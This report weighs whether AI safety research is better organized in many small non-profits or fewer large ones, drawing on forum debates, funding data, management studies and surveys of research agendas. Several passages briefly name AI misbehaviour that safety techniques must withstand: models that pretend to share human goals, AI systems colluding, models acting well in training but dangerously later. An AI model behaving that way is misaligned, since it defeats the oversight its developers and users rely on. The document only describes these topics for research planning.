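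All of these figures come from charities' own accounts. Lecy and Searing, using 25 years of American data, found that reported overhead had fallen, mainly through deep cuts to administration. They connect this to donors who expect low overhead and to misleading financial reports. A low figure can therefore mean that an organization has underinvested in the systems it needs. Reported overhead also rises sharply when a non-profit's revenue reaches $100,000 and diminishes at $550,000. At Hobbhahn's prices a group of six would cost $600,000 to $1.8 million a year, which is already past that range, while a group of one or two would not be past it.

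### Whether people produce more in small organizations

Extra effort could reverse a 7% difference in research time. In the example, the 45 researchers in small organizations could match the 48 by each working less than three extra hours a week. Joel Tan of CEARCH, a small research organization, replied to Gooen that founders and early staff work far harder because they feel the organization is theirs. Gooen answered that it depends on the alternative. He would expect to do less useful work inside a mediocre organization, but he could see himself doing well in one that gave him resources and freedom. He has found running a tiny team isolating and expects to learn more slowly in one.

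Both sides also cite evidence about companies. Gooen argues that large technology companies turn talent into market value more efficiently than start-ups. Companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator had reached a combined value of $600 billion since 2005, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. Ben West, another commenter, thought percentage growth was the fairer measure. Apple grew 90-fold, but Airbnb grew about 46,000-fold, from $1.8 million to $83 billion. Each of them chose an unusually successful company, and market value is a poor guide to what a researcher achieves in a year.

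Joel McGuire, who works at a tiny research organization, quoted the most relevant study offered in the exchange, a 2023 paper by the economists Akcigit and Goldschlag. Compared with inventors hired by young firms, those hired by incumbents earned 12.6% more, but their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. Gooen was suspicious of the drop in output because he thought a big company's inventions might influence more people in the long run, and that large firms would decentralize if doing so made them so much more productive.

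If the finding carried over to the invented example, the 48 researchers in the large organization would produce only as much as 43 to 45 in small ones, and the large organization would lose its advantage. The finding probably doesn't carry over directly, because an AI safety organization of 60 people is hardly an incumbent, and young firms differ from established ones in more than size. It is more relevant to someone considering a frontier AI company than to someone considering a non-profit the size of METR.

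### Moving people between projects

Gooen's post is about organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. He wrote it quickly and asked readers to take it "with a big grain of salt". He works under the model he criticizes, so his interests don't obviously favor his conclusion.

A large organization can staff a new project from its existing teams. Gooen's example is Amazon, which built the first version of its Prime service in under two months, largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly assign the right people. Nobody has that authority over a group of small organizations, and their directors are especially hard to move because many hold the relationships with funders. Gooen had seen several projects, including funding rounds, that needed trusted people for a few weeks or months. AI safety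 has so few grantmakers that borrowed reviewers would be useful now, although many would come from organizations competing for the same money.

Someone at a small organization who wants to try another team often has to resign and apply for a new job. Gooen says this can take 2 to 6 months or more, though this is his impression and he gives no data. A wait that long would use up between a third and all of a six-month project. Employees may also worry about resentment from colleagues.

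Angelina Li, who commented on Gooen's draft, thought small organizations coordinate more than you would expect from their number. Her example was Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator where charity founders train together and keep in touch afterwards. But she couldn't recall any staff moving between the charities it had started, which supports his point.

Merging organizations would not automatically make it easier to move staff between projects. Another commenter, Jason, imagined 20 tiny organizations becoming one, with donors reserving 75% of the money for particular projects and letting the rest pay for shared costs. Managers could then reassign someone only if the receiving project had money to pay them. The merged organization would be flexible only if funders trusted it with unrestricted grants. Some funders prefer separate organizations so that a manager cannot move their money to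 a different project.

Nick Laing, who runs a small health organization in Uganda, thinks that a charity should do one thing for many years and get good at it, and that too much flexibility dilutes its work. That advice suits a health service better than AI research, where a new model can make a project obsolete within months. Someone who expects to change research topics frequently has good reason to choose an employer with several teams and money it can move between them.

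### Closing a project that has lost its case

Gooen says that small organizations also tend to close slowly. When funders cut back, a team typically waits 2 to 6 months for a decision on its application. Many rejected teams expect another funder to be interested, so they go through one or two more rounds of applications before cutting staff. As a result, 4 to 18 months can pass between the first application and the decision to stop. Some organizations then survive as what Gooen calls zombies, with most of their staff gone or discouraged but enough money to stay open. Funders contribute to this because they rarely tell anyone to shut down, and instead say the project isn't a fit and suggest other funders.

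A large organization can end a project quickly and give its best people other work, but it may not do so. A commenter quoted an essay by the LessWrong writer Raemon, who warned that in growing organizations projects "acquire inertia and never stop" because they look good to managers. A small organization can be easier to close, since no other department depends on it and no senior manager has to admit a mistake to a rival. Li added that someone testing a new service alone can learn within a few months whether it works, while negotiating a place inside an established organization might take longer.

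In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn argues that little is lost when an organization fails, because its staff could probably join another one and would bring useful skills with them. This is more plausible for experienced staff than for juniors, because organizations now hire so selectively. A founder can also avoid a drawn-out closure by deciding before the first grant what result would make the team disband, as Hobbhahn's half-year trial allows.

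### One legal failure and many projects

Separate organizations limit the damage when something goes badly wrong. Effective Ventures was a charity that hosted many effective altruism projects. Gooen had heard that FTX's collapse caused trouble for all of them, including those with no other connection to FTX. He doubts this proves the charity was too big. It had perhaps 100 employees, compared with about 1,600 at the Gates Foundation. But the trouble spread through a shared legal entity, which matters more here than headcount.

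Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten projects has a 2% chance per year of a legal disaster that destroys its organization. If the projects are separate, the expected loss is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 projects a year. If they share one organization, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and any disaster destroys all ten, so the expected loss is 1.8 projects a year. With six people per project, the shared organization's expected loss is larger by about ten people's work a year, more than three times what it saves on overhead. The extra loss equals the overhead saving when each project's risk is about 0.6% a year.

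The real break-even risk is higher because few legal failures would destroy every project, and a large organization can pay for lawyers who make such failures rarer. Jason suggested putting riskier projects into separate organizations with few assets. Donors can also legally restrict gifts to one project, which partly protects that money from claims against the others. Gooen accepts much of this and lists severe legal or reputational liability as one good reason to create a new non-profit. By that standard, an advocacy group that expects lawsuits has a better reason to be independent than a mathematical research group.

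### Job security, leave and influence on policy

Greg S, who manages a small effective altruism organization, agreed with Gooen and added that a small organization funded by short grants usually can't offer good parental leave, stable employment or internal promotion. He said that explaining his funding to good candidates puts them off. He thinks the model also makes the movement less diverse, because only a limited group of people accept such risks.

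He compared two ways of spending the same money. Ten organizations, each with a six-month grant for one researcher, will offer ten short contracts, and work may stop if someone falls ill. One organization could employ five or six people for a year and reassign work when somebody is away. Jason replied that this depends on how funders give as well as on size, and that a large organization living on the same short grants could be "the worst of both worlds". Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, a relatively large organization, said most funders other than Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to make the multi-year commitments a large organization needs.

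A small organization can be a safer employer than a large one for a while. Jason's example was a team of two with a grant for the current year and six months of reserves. Its bylaws bind it to its mission, whereas a large employer can decide at any time that a project no longer matters. Gooen thought the last 3 to 8 months of a grant were still stressful, and could think of few people laid off at the larger organizations he knew. An applicant with a family can learn more by asking how many months of funding an employer has, what leave it pays for, and what happened to the staff of its last cancelled project than by looking at its size.

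Greg S also believes that a movement split into many small organizations has less influence on policy than its total size deserves. He wanted funders to concentrate their money for work in Australia on one or a few organizations. Li saw benefits in keeping policy groups separate, so that officials don't closely associate them with each other. Neither described a case in which size changed a government's decision. But a new advocacy group needs time to become known to officials, whereas an established one can introduce a new employee to them in the first week. A new research group doesn't need introductions to publish its results.

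## How much does inexperienced management matter, and how often do new organizations fail?

Overhead takes time from research, and poor management can waste the time that remains. This risk is greater at new organizations than at established ones because a new organization usually has only one manager, who may never have managed anyone before.

### One founder with four jobs

In an organization of five, the founder usually leads the research, manages the other four people, raises the money and deals with hiring, pay and complaints. A part-time board oversees the founder. A larger organization divides the founder's work among several people, but here nobody else can take over when the founder has too much to do.

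Suppose a founder with four staff works 45 hours a week. Meeting each person for an hour and spending two hours on their work takes 12 hours. Fundraising takes 8 hours, hiring and personnel 6, and contracts and accounts 4, which leaves 15 for leading the research. If fundraising rises to 20 hours a week in the month before a grant deadline, finding the extra 12 hours could mean cutting research to 3 hours a week or not supervising staff at all.

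Conflict is also harder to handle in a small organization. At a large employer, a researcher who falls out with a manager can go to the personnel department or the manager's boss. In a group of five, the founder does both jobs, so the researcher can only turn to board members, who may be strangers. One commenter on *There should be more AI safety orgs* thought that more independent organizations would mean more "mental health spirals", more leaks of dangerous information and more research that accidentally made AI more capable. The commenter gave no cases, but an experienced manager might notice such problems early.

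### Boards in place of managers

One argument for founding new organizations is that existing ones don't have enough managers to oversee more projects. Gooen thinks that a new organization needs a good board instead of a good manager, that a good board is harder to find, and that running a tiny organization is an added burden.

Gooen says that management is typically a full-time paid job, while board members typically do the work as a minor side project. Managers answer to someone above them, and decent employers train them and offer them a career. Nobody manages boards, and they often keep their decisions private. Gooen believes that many board members in Britain cannot accept pay, and says that few American organizations offer much. Staff also typically choose the board, which he calls "a very obvious bias", since the people overseeing the founder may owe their seats to the founder.

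A board also gives a director much less attention than a manager would. A board that meets the director for three hours every quarter spends 12 hours a year with them, while a manager who meets them for an hour a week spends about 48.

Gooen suspects that established institutions encourage people to leave and start new organizations partly because an institution would be blamed for its own bad managers, but not for another organization's bad board. He proposes that the field find good board members and pay them where the law allows. He also wants funders to take on some management duties, such as telling an organization to change course.

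His argument understates the need for management. A board doesn't supervise junior researchers, so a new organization needs a good manager as well as a good board. But his argument overstates the demand on experienced people's time. They can sit on several boards while keeping a full-time job, whereas managing a team would take most of their week. Founding can therefore let the field's experienced people support more work, if the founder can manage the staff.

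### Whether founders can learn to manage

Hobbhahn, writing three months after Gooen, was more hopeful. He thought excellent management was hard but achievable, and in his "very limited" experience it mostly depended on whether an organization prioritized building up its management. He recommended starting with the basic advice in good books and then experimenting. Apollo Research had also written internal guides to hiring, management and the research process, which he offered to share under some conditions. He expected first-time research leaders to make many mistakes and then grow into the job, and he thought trying and failing was better than not trying.

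Experiments in manufacturing support part of this. Between 2008 and 2011, researchers randomly chose which of 17 Indian textile firms would receive free management consulting, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. The comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems, while the others also got help carrying out the recommendations.

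The Innovation Growth Lab reports that in the plants the consultants helped, quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth and output rose by 9.4% on average. Productivity rose by 16.6%, and annual profits by about $325,000. The consultants charged $75,000 per plant, half their normal rate. *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports that the firms had opened more plants within three years, and concludes that they had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information.

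That conclusion favors Hobbhahn, because a founder can get information. But the plants that received only a diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and clearly defined responsibilities. A founder who reads a management book is in a similar position, so the trial suggests that a first-time founder would gain more from an experienced adviser who works alongside them for several months.

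*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) reports on a survey of 35,000 American manufacturing plants, conducted with the US Census Bureau in 2010 and again in 2015. Management practices accounted for more than 20% of the variation in productivity between plants, at least as much as research spending, information technology or workers' skills. The survey cannot show that management caused the differences in productivity, since well-managed plants may be better in other ways, but the Indian trial makes a causal link more plausible.

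In the same survey, about 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm, so a good employer does not guarantee a good manager. If research organizations vary in the same way, an applicant will learn more by talking to people who work under their prospective manager than from the employer's reputation.

Neither study included research groups, and some of the gains could not carry over. A weaving plant can count its defects daily and cut its inventory, while a research group has little inventory and may wait years to learn whether it chose a good project. Feedback is particularly weak for AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that non-profits can't use rising revenue as a sign that something is working, and that a founder may spend years trying to prevent a catastrophe without being able to measure the effect.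 This makes it harder to follow Hobbhahn's advice to learn by experimenting. A founder gets faster feedback on managing people, because missed deadlines and resignations are easy to see.

Even if better management raised a research group's productivity by only half as much as in the Indian plants, the gain would be about 8%. In the earlier invented comparison, the large organization's advantage in research staff over ten small ones was slightly less, at 7%.

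### Who is available to manage

A founder who wants to share the work will have trouble hiring someone senior. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that experienced heads of operations are scarce, based on unpublished data and interviews with people in the field, including five that Zurek conducted with senior operations professionals. Employers usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to AI safety, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment.

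This problem is harder for small organizations. Organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but people who run programmes or look after staff generally need to understand AI safety. A large organization has many jobs that outsiders can fill, but in a small one the same person often does everything, so almost every operations job requires some knowledge of the field.

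Zurek keeps no statistics but believes that a significant share of the leaders of AI safety non-profits are or were researchers, because the training fellowships select for research skill. Incubators and funders reinforce this pattern by favoring people with a reputation from research. People chosen for research ability aren't necessarily good at strategy or management.

A shortage of leaders can also be hard to see from outside. Zurek has heard of a few organizations that spent a long time looking for a leader. When a leader leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the organization no longer appears to have a vacancy. In a 2024 survey, people coordinating effective altruism expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit, but the survey covered the whole movement, so it is only weak evidence about AI safety.

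In most companies and political parties, people compete for the top jobs because these bring money, status and influence. In AI safety, as Zurek and Kidd both argue, the top jobs bring researchers little extra reward. Leading an organization is more attractive to people who would otherwise work in operations, because leaders earn more than operations staff, but few such people come through the fellowships.

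Some people outside the field have the management experience that people in it say it lacks. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had led a team as a senior data scientist and spent about $10,000 a week on training models. He then worked independently on alignment for about a year and a half, and many AI safety employers rejected him. He wanted to found an organization and thought he could keep a handful of employees busy. He later wrote that the post had led him to a good position.

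### What the largest funder asks of founders

Funders can protect themselves against inexperienced management by being stricter with founders. Cotra told Hobbhahn that Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for founders in 2023 because seed grants often led to complications, which she didn't describe.

Her team had also not had time to develop a general policy on new research organizations, so each proposal needed its own long investigation. She said she could imagine changing her mind after more thought. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, wrote that even if the fund's income doubled, it would probably prioritize independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organizations.

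Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since begun to look for founders. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects. It is also recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it now considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist. It believes that many people, especially at frontier AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects.

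The foundation offers three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organization over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Set up an organization with an exceptional founding team, or expand a proven one |

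At Hobbhahn's 2023 prices, a group of five needs $0.5 million to $1.5 million for a year, so a pre-seed grant could pay for the group and for someone to take over its operations. The foundation also wants founders to pay themselves properly and offer competitive salaries, and calls worries about pay "usually a solvable problem". This reduces one disincentive to leading that Zurek describes, at least for founders who win a grant.

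Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether Cotra's higher bar still applies. It welcomes applicants with any one of several strengths, including technical ability, research expertise, communication skills and experience founding or expanding an organization, so management experience helps but isn't required. It discourages people from founding if they can't commit considerable time over several years, and notes that an existing organization may be better placed to run a project that depends on its expertise, reputation or scarce resources. It strongly recommends talking to people who already work on the problem before starting something new.

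The new organizations that Coefficient Giving has chosen to publicize have eminent leaders. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, to help set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. That approval took 12 days from the first conversation. These cases show how quickly the foundation will now back someone with an outstanding record, but they are poor evidence of what a 27-year-old with two published papers can expect. The foundation also warns that it won't answer every submission, so unsuccessful applicants may not learn why they were turned down.

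Funding has grown faster than Hazell's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the whole field would suggest. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Some of these commitments cover several years, so organizations will spend less than that in 2026. The foundation still says staff time is the main limit on its work.

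### How many new organizations survive

Zurek had no figures for how many AI safety organizations survive, but guesses that of the "low tens" founded each year, somewhat fewer survive and "perhaps just a few" have real impact. If 30 start in a year and three have real impact, the success rate is 10%, but both numbers are only one reading of that guess.

In the call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS says that 10% of the people who finished before 2025 helped to found an AI safety or security start-up that is still active, such as Timaeus or Theorem Labs. This figure can't show how often new organizations fail, because MATS counts only founders whose start-ups are still active. If another 10% had founded organizations that closed, only half of the founders would still have an active one, but MATS would report the same 10%.

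The figure also counts people rather than organizations. MATS had trained more than 450 researchers by then, 98 of them in the latest programme, so roughly 350 at most had graduated before 2025. Ten percent of that is about 35 people, or about 17 organizations if each had two founders from MATS. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* has a similar limitation. It asked alumni about other "impactful outcomes", and they were unlikely to list failures in response. Sixteen people listed outcomes, among them the founding of new research organizations, and one said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

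Incubators could measure survival more easily, because they know everyone who started. Catalyze Impact has introduced 11 new organizations from one cohort, including Luthien, which is building tools to keep untrusted AI systems under control, and Wiser Human, a London group with two co-founders that had not yet decided whether to be a non-profit. Checking on all 11 in a few years would show how many survived, but the result would only describe founders whom an incubator had already selected. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had applied to a few incubators and investment funds without success, and thought that a co-founder would have helped.

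McAleese's founding dates (16 organizations from 2022, 16 from 2023 and 25 from 2024) give a rough idea of what closure rates are plausible. If these are the survivors, the number originally founded depends on how many close each year:

organizations founded = survivors ÷ (1 − yearly closure rate)^years

The table treats the 2022 group as three years old, the 2023 group as two and the 2024 group as one.

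| Yearly closure rate | Founded in 2022 | Founded in 2023 | Founded in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| 25% | 38 | 28 | 33 |
| 40% | 74 | 44 | 42 |

If 40% of organizations closed each year, founders would have started 74 in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Zurek's "low tens". Annual closure rates of 10% and 25% both fit. At 10%, 73% of new organizations would survive three years, and at 25%, 42% would, so we can't tell from these data whether most new organizations last. McAleese's lists also include some university groups and government offices, which probably close less often than independent start-ups.

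Hobbhahn argues that the field would lose very little by funding new organizations even if more than half of them failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have no way to contribute. He also rejects the objection that new organizations would keep good people away from safety teams at frontier AI companies. He argues that those companies could probably hire anyone they wanted because they have more money, computing power and status. His argument works best for people with no other offer in the field. It leaves out the time that grantmakers spend investigating each proposal, which Cotra described as extremely scarce in her reply. It also leaves out the loss when a senior researcher leaves a productive job to join a group that closes after a year.

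Closure is a poor measure of failure. In the Indian trial, competition had not forced badly managed firms out of business, and a non-profit with a loyal donor faces even less pressure to close. Hobbhahn counts OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's bets that didn't turn out as hoped, even though it survived and grew into one of the leading developers of advanced AI after receiving a large early grant from the funder.

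Redwood Research shows that early judgments can also be too harsh. In 2023, Hobbhahn said it had wanted to grow fairly quickly but had recently decided to shrink. Critics had attacked it, but he thought that even on the worst interpretation it had trained many talented researchers. By September 2026, two of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years so that Redwood could expand.

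## Do more organizations lead to more varied research?

Nobody knows which approach will make advanced AI safe, so the field has good reason to try many at once. Separate organizations can help by protecting unusual research agendas. At a large employer, a manager who loses faith in a project can end it, while a small organization with its own grant can continue until the money runs out. Hobbhahn points out that nobody can reliably identify the best researchers in advance, which is a similar reason to support many of them.

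More organizations lead to more varied research only if the new ones study different things. If they mostly repeat each other's work, the field pays for extra administration and gains little variety.

### Ten agendas, three agendas or one

Suppose each agenda has a 5% chance of solving the problem, and that one agenda's success or failure tells us nothing about the others. If *n* organizations each follow a different agenda, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

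chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For ten agendas this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the ten organizations share only three distinct agendas, and duplicates add nothing, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The duplication removes almost two-thirds of the benefit.

The 14% is a lower limit, because a duplicate usually adds something. It may catch the first team's mistakes or do the same work better. If every duplicate were an independent attempt with its own 5% chance, the total would return to 40%.

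Putting everyone on one agenda could work better than either ten different agendas or three shared ones. Suppose ten organizations of six people merge, and all 60 work on one agenda. To beat the ten different agendas, the merged group must raise that agenda's chance of success from 5% to more than 40%, an eightfold gain from ten times the staff. To beat the three shared agendas, it needs slightly less than a threefold gain. The table shows the results under two invented assumptions about how a group's size affects its chance of success.

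| How 60 people work | Effect of a larger team | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agendas, six people each | None assumed | 40% |
| Three agendas shared by ten organizations, duplicates add nothing | None assumed | 14% |
| One agenda, 60 people | Each doubling of staff raises the chance by half | 19% |
| Three agendas, 20 people each | Each doubling of staff raises the chance by half | 27% |
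| One agenda, 60 people | The chance rises in proportion to staff | 50% |

Ten organizations that copy each other do worse than one large organization with a single agenda, even when each extra staff member adds less than the last. Three well-staffed teams do better than either. Ten organizations with different agendas do best, unless each extra staff member adds almost as much as the last. That could happen if an agenda needs a team of a certain size to work at all, for example because the team has to train its own large model.

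### Agendas that fail for the same reason

The 40% figure also depends on the agendas failing independently. Suppose all ten rely on one assumption, such as that people can check an AI system's work more easily than they can do the work themselves. If the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each agenda still has a 5% chance overall, the chance of at least one success falls to 33%. If the assumption has only a 20% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success falls to 19%, about the same as for four independent agendas.

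In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) looked for shared weaknesses of this kind among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They considered seven conditions that might defeat the techniques, including sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to share human goals, and AI systems that collude with each other.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the answers they prefer. In another, an AI system does the rating using written rules. In the third, called weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that the second and third could fail under the same six of the seven conditions, and the first under five of those six. If three organizations each worked on a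 different one of these techniques, their research would look varied but would mostly succeed or fail together.

Other pairs complement each other better, such as AI debate and representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The only condition on the list that defeats both is that a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. That condition threatens all seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

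Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as other techniques. This supports founding an organization with a distinctive agenda, but it may cost more than a small group can raise. They expect Scientist AI to sacrifice a lot of performance and doubt that competing companies would accept the loss, so they suggest publicly funded projects instead. A group of five could still work on the theory or run small tests.

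They rated the techniques by reasoning about them rather than running experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory. In one case, they describe risks for a technique that their summary table marks as free of those risks. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they think may fail for different reasons. Organizations such as METR and Apollo Research may therefore add more independence than the comparison can show.

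### How the field's work is spread

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), funded by Coefficient Giving, is the widest recent survey of technical work. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 agendas. The 2025 headcount includes about as many technical organizations, but agendas and organizations don't match one to one. The review's *Methodology* describes "a messy many-to-many relation" between agendas, papers and organizations. For example, the review connects Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm.

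Staff are spread very unevenly across the agendas. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by training it on judgments of its output. Most are on the companies' own training teams, and many would not count as safety staff elsewhere. Between 10 and 50 people work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) also matches agendas to a list of basic problems. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the problem that an AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist being shut down or changed.

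The team spent about two hours on each entry and mostly used public papers and posts. Arb says it tries to include early-stage ideas but generally fails, so the review is likely to miss a small organization with a strange idea.

Conference papers show a similar concentration. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 about safety. Three topics accounted for 72% of these:

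| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (what goes on inside a model) | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk combined | 28 | 1% |

The safety papers also used similar methods. About 94% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and fewer than 1% used evidence from AI systems in real use. Silva wrote the paper to argue that AI safety ignores harm to Black communities, and found that only eight of the safety papers mentioned race.

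These figures have two main weaknesses. The models classified papers from titles and abstracts alone, and when the study's model disagreed with a second one, a human checker agreed with the study's label only 73% of the time. The count also leaves out work that never reaches a conference. Arb Research notes that OpenAI now publishes much of its public safety work in the long reports that accompany new models, and small AI safety organizations often publish on forums and their own websites. The count of 28 papers therefore understates the amount of work on control and dangerous capabilities, although the concentration at conferences is probably real.

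The data on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, support the argument for separate organizations. Its output rose from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew enormously. The 2025 headcount lists three active organizations devoted to it (CORAL, Dovetail Research and Orthogonal), with eight staff between them. Few large employers seem to want this work, and small organizations have kept some of it going.

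Whether the concentration is harmful depends on what present research can achieve, which is disputed. In mid-2026, two AI safety workers argued in a forum post, *PSA*, that very few people work directly on aligning a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than humans. They listed the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, a newly announced group called Sequent and some scattered individuals. They noted that neither of them worked on alignment, and later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative".

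One respondent estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. They expected many techniques for current models, such as supervising them on hard tasks and understanding how they generalize, to remain useful as models improve. But they agreed that the field undervalues foundational research, since incremental methods might break down if AI progress became very fast. Whether someone thinks it sensible to have 500 people, nearly the whole field, on one agenda will depend on whether they expect present methods to carry over.

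### What new organizations choose to study

The 2025 headcount assigns each technical entry to a category, which allows a rough test of whether newcomers differ from one another. It lists 30 entries founded from 2023 to 2025, including a few government bodies and university or company teams.

| Category | New entries | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7 | 65 |
| Safety of language models | 6 | 20 |
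| AI security | 4 | 18 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 100 |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | 20 |
| Eight categories with one newcomer each | 8 | 20 |

Twenty of the 30 newcomers fall into four categories. The eight that are alone in their categories study subjects such as cooperation between several AI systems, mathematically provable safety and the risk that AI locks in one set of values or rulers. Those eight together have 20 staff, fewer than the interpretability company Goodfire. Founding new organizations has produced more variety than the 14% example assumes, but much less than the 40% example assumes. The categories are crude, though, and two interpretability groups may use completely different methods.

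Hobbhahn's advice to founders makes some duplication likely. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he responds to the objection that the field needs great agendas more than organizations. He thinks a new group can copy first and develop its own ideas later. He says it could also spend a year or so extending an existing agenda or doing projects that other organizations want to outsource. He also named two young researchers with unusual agendas, and would have given them more than $500,000 for a year to develop their ideas. One worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

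Someone commenting on a planned incubator for AI safety organizations doubted that copying would lead so naturally to originality. By this account, copying teaches a team to move quickly in a direction somebody else has chosen. An organization can change direction later, the commenter wrote, but few do unless they intended to from the start. The commenter also thought Hobbhahn's list of options left out the most important one, spending time understanding the problem and forming new approaches.

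The commenter argued that funders and incubators make this worse when they expect a concrete agenda and a clear path to impact within a few months. Applicants can meet that deadline by extending familiar work, but someone with a half-formed idea usually can't. New founders also come from the same jobs and have the same skills as everyone else in the field. Making it easier to found any kind of organization would therefore mostly produce more of the same kinds of research.

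The commenter's remedy was longer funding. A team with six months of funding to explore will avoid risky ideas, because the organization may close if the first one fails. The commenter thought two years of guaranteed funding was a more realistic minimum, and suggested that funders could promise it to the people even if they gave the organization only a short grant. Hobbhahn's half-year trial and Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants of 9 to 18 months are both shorter than that. They suit a founder who already knows what to test, but one who is still looking for an approach should ask for longer funding.

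The disagreement is partly about what a new organization is for. If the aim is to give more people jobs and training, a year of replication is useful, and the field probably needs more of it. But a founder who plans to start with replication can't also count more varied research as a benefit of the first year, and could do the same work at an established organization with less overhead.

### Policy organizations that resemble one another

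Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, makes a similar complaint about policy work. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), he argues that AI safety policy organizations are more like each other than like any other group. They take similar positions on the same broad range of issues and rarely disagree in public. He attributes this to a small set of early funders, closely connected leaders who defer to each other's ideas, and new groups that copied a successful blueprint, not to a shortage of organizations or money.

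Leicht says most of these organizations also do the same four jobs: presenting expert opinion, developing policy, lobbying officials and talking to the public. He thinks the jobs interfere with each other, because campaigners may need to be loud and partisan, while researchers need officials in every party to trust them. He would like more organizations to do only one of these jobs, or to work on a single subject such as AI agents.

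Separate organizations can also pursue conflicting policy strategies if outsiders see them as unconnected. One could ally with trade unions that fear job losses, while another tries to win over security officials who distrust anything that looks like an attempt to slow technology. A single organization would struggle to do both.

The last condition matters because a separate organization can shield others from its lawsuits but not necessarily from political damage, since politicians may still treat them all as one movement. Leicht's example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Some organizations fought hard for it, and when the effort backfired, most safety organizations suffered, including ones that had taken less risk. He compares this with the climate movement, where extreme protests hurt some groups but not those with a clearly different focus.

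Leicht relies on examples and his own impressions, not a count, and he accepts that there may be more disagreement in private. His argument is still useful to a prospective founder. Another general policy group with the usual mix of research and lobbying would add staff to the field but little variety. A group with close ties to one party, or one that works only on cyberattacks, could do work that general groups can't.

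### Small teams and small organizations

People who favor small organizations can also point to research on team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by how later authors cited it:

disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. Suppose 12 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite both, and 4 cite only the older work. The score is (12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has largely replaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means people treat it as an addition to that work.

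As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, patents by 30 and software by 50. Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write one of the most cited papers, but solo papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive. Most of the difference remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers that the same scientist had written in teams of different sizes, so it doesn't arise just because different kinds of people choose different teams.

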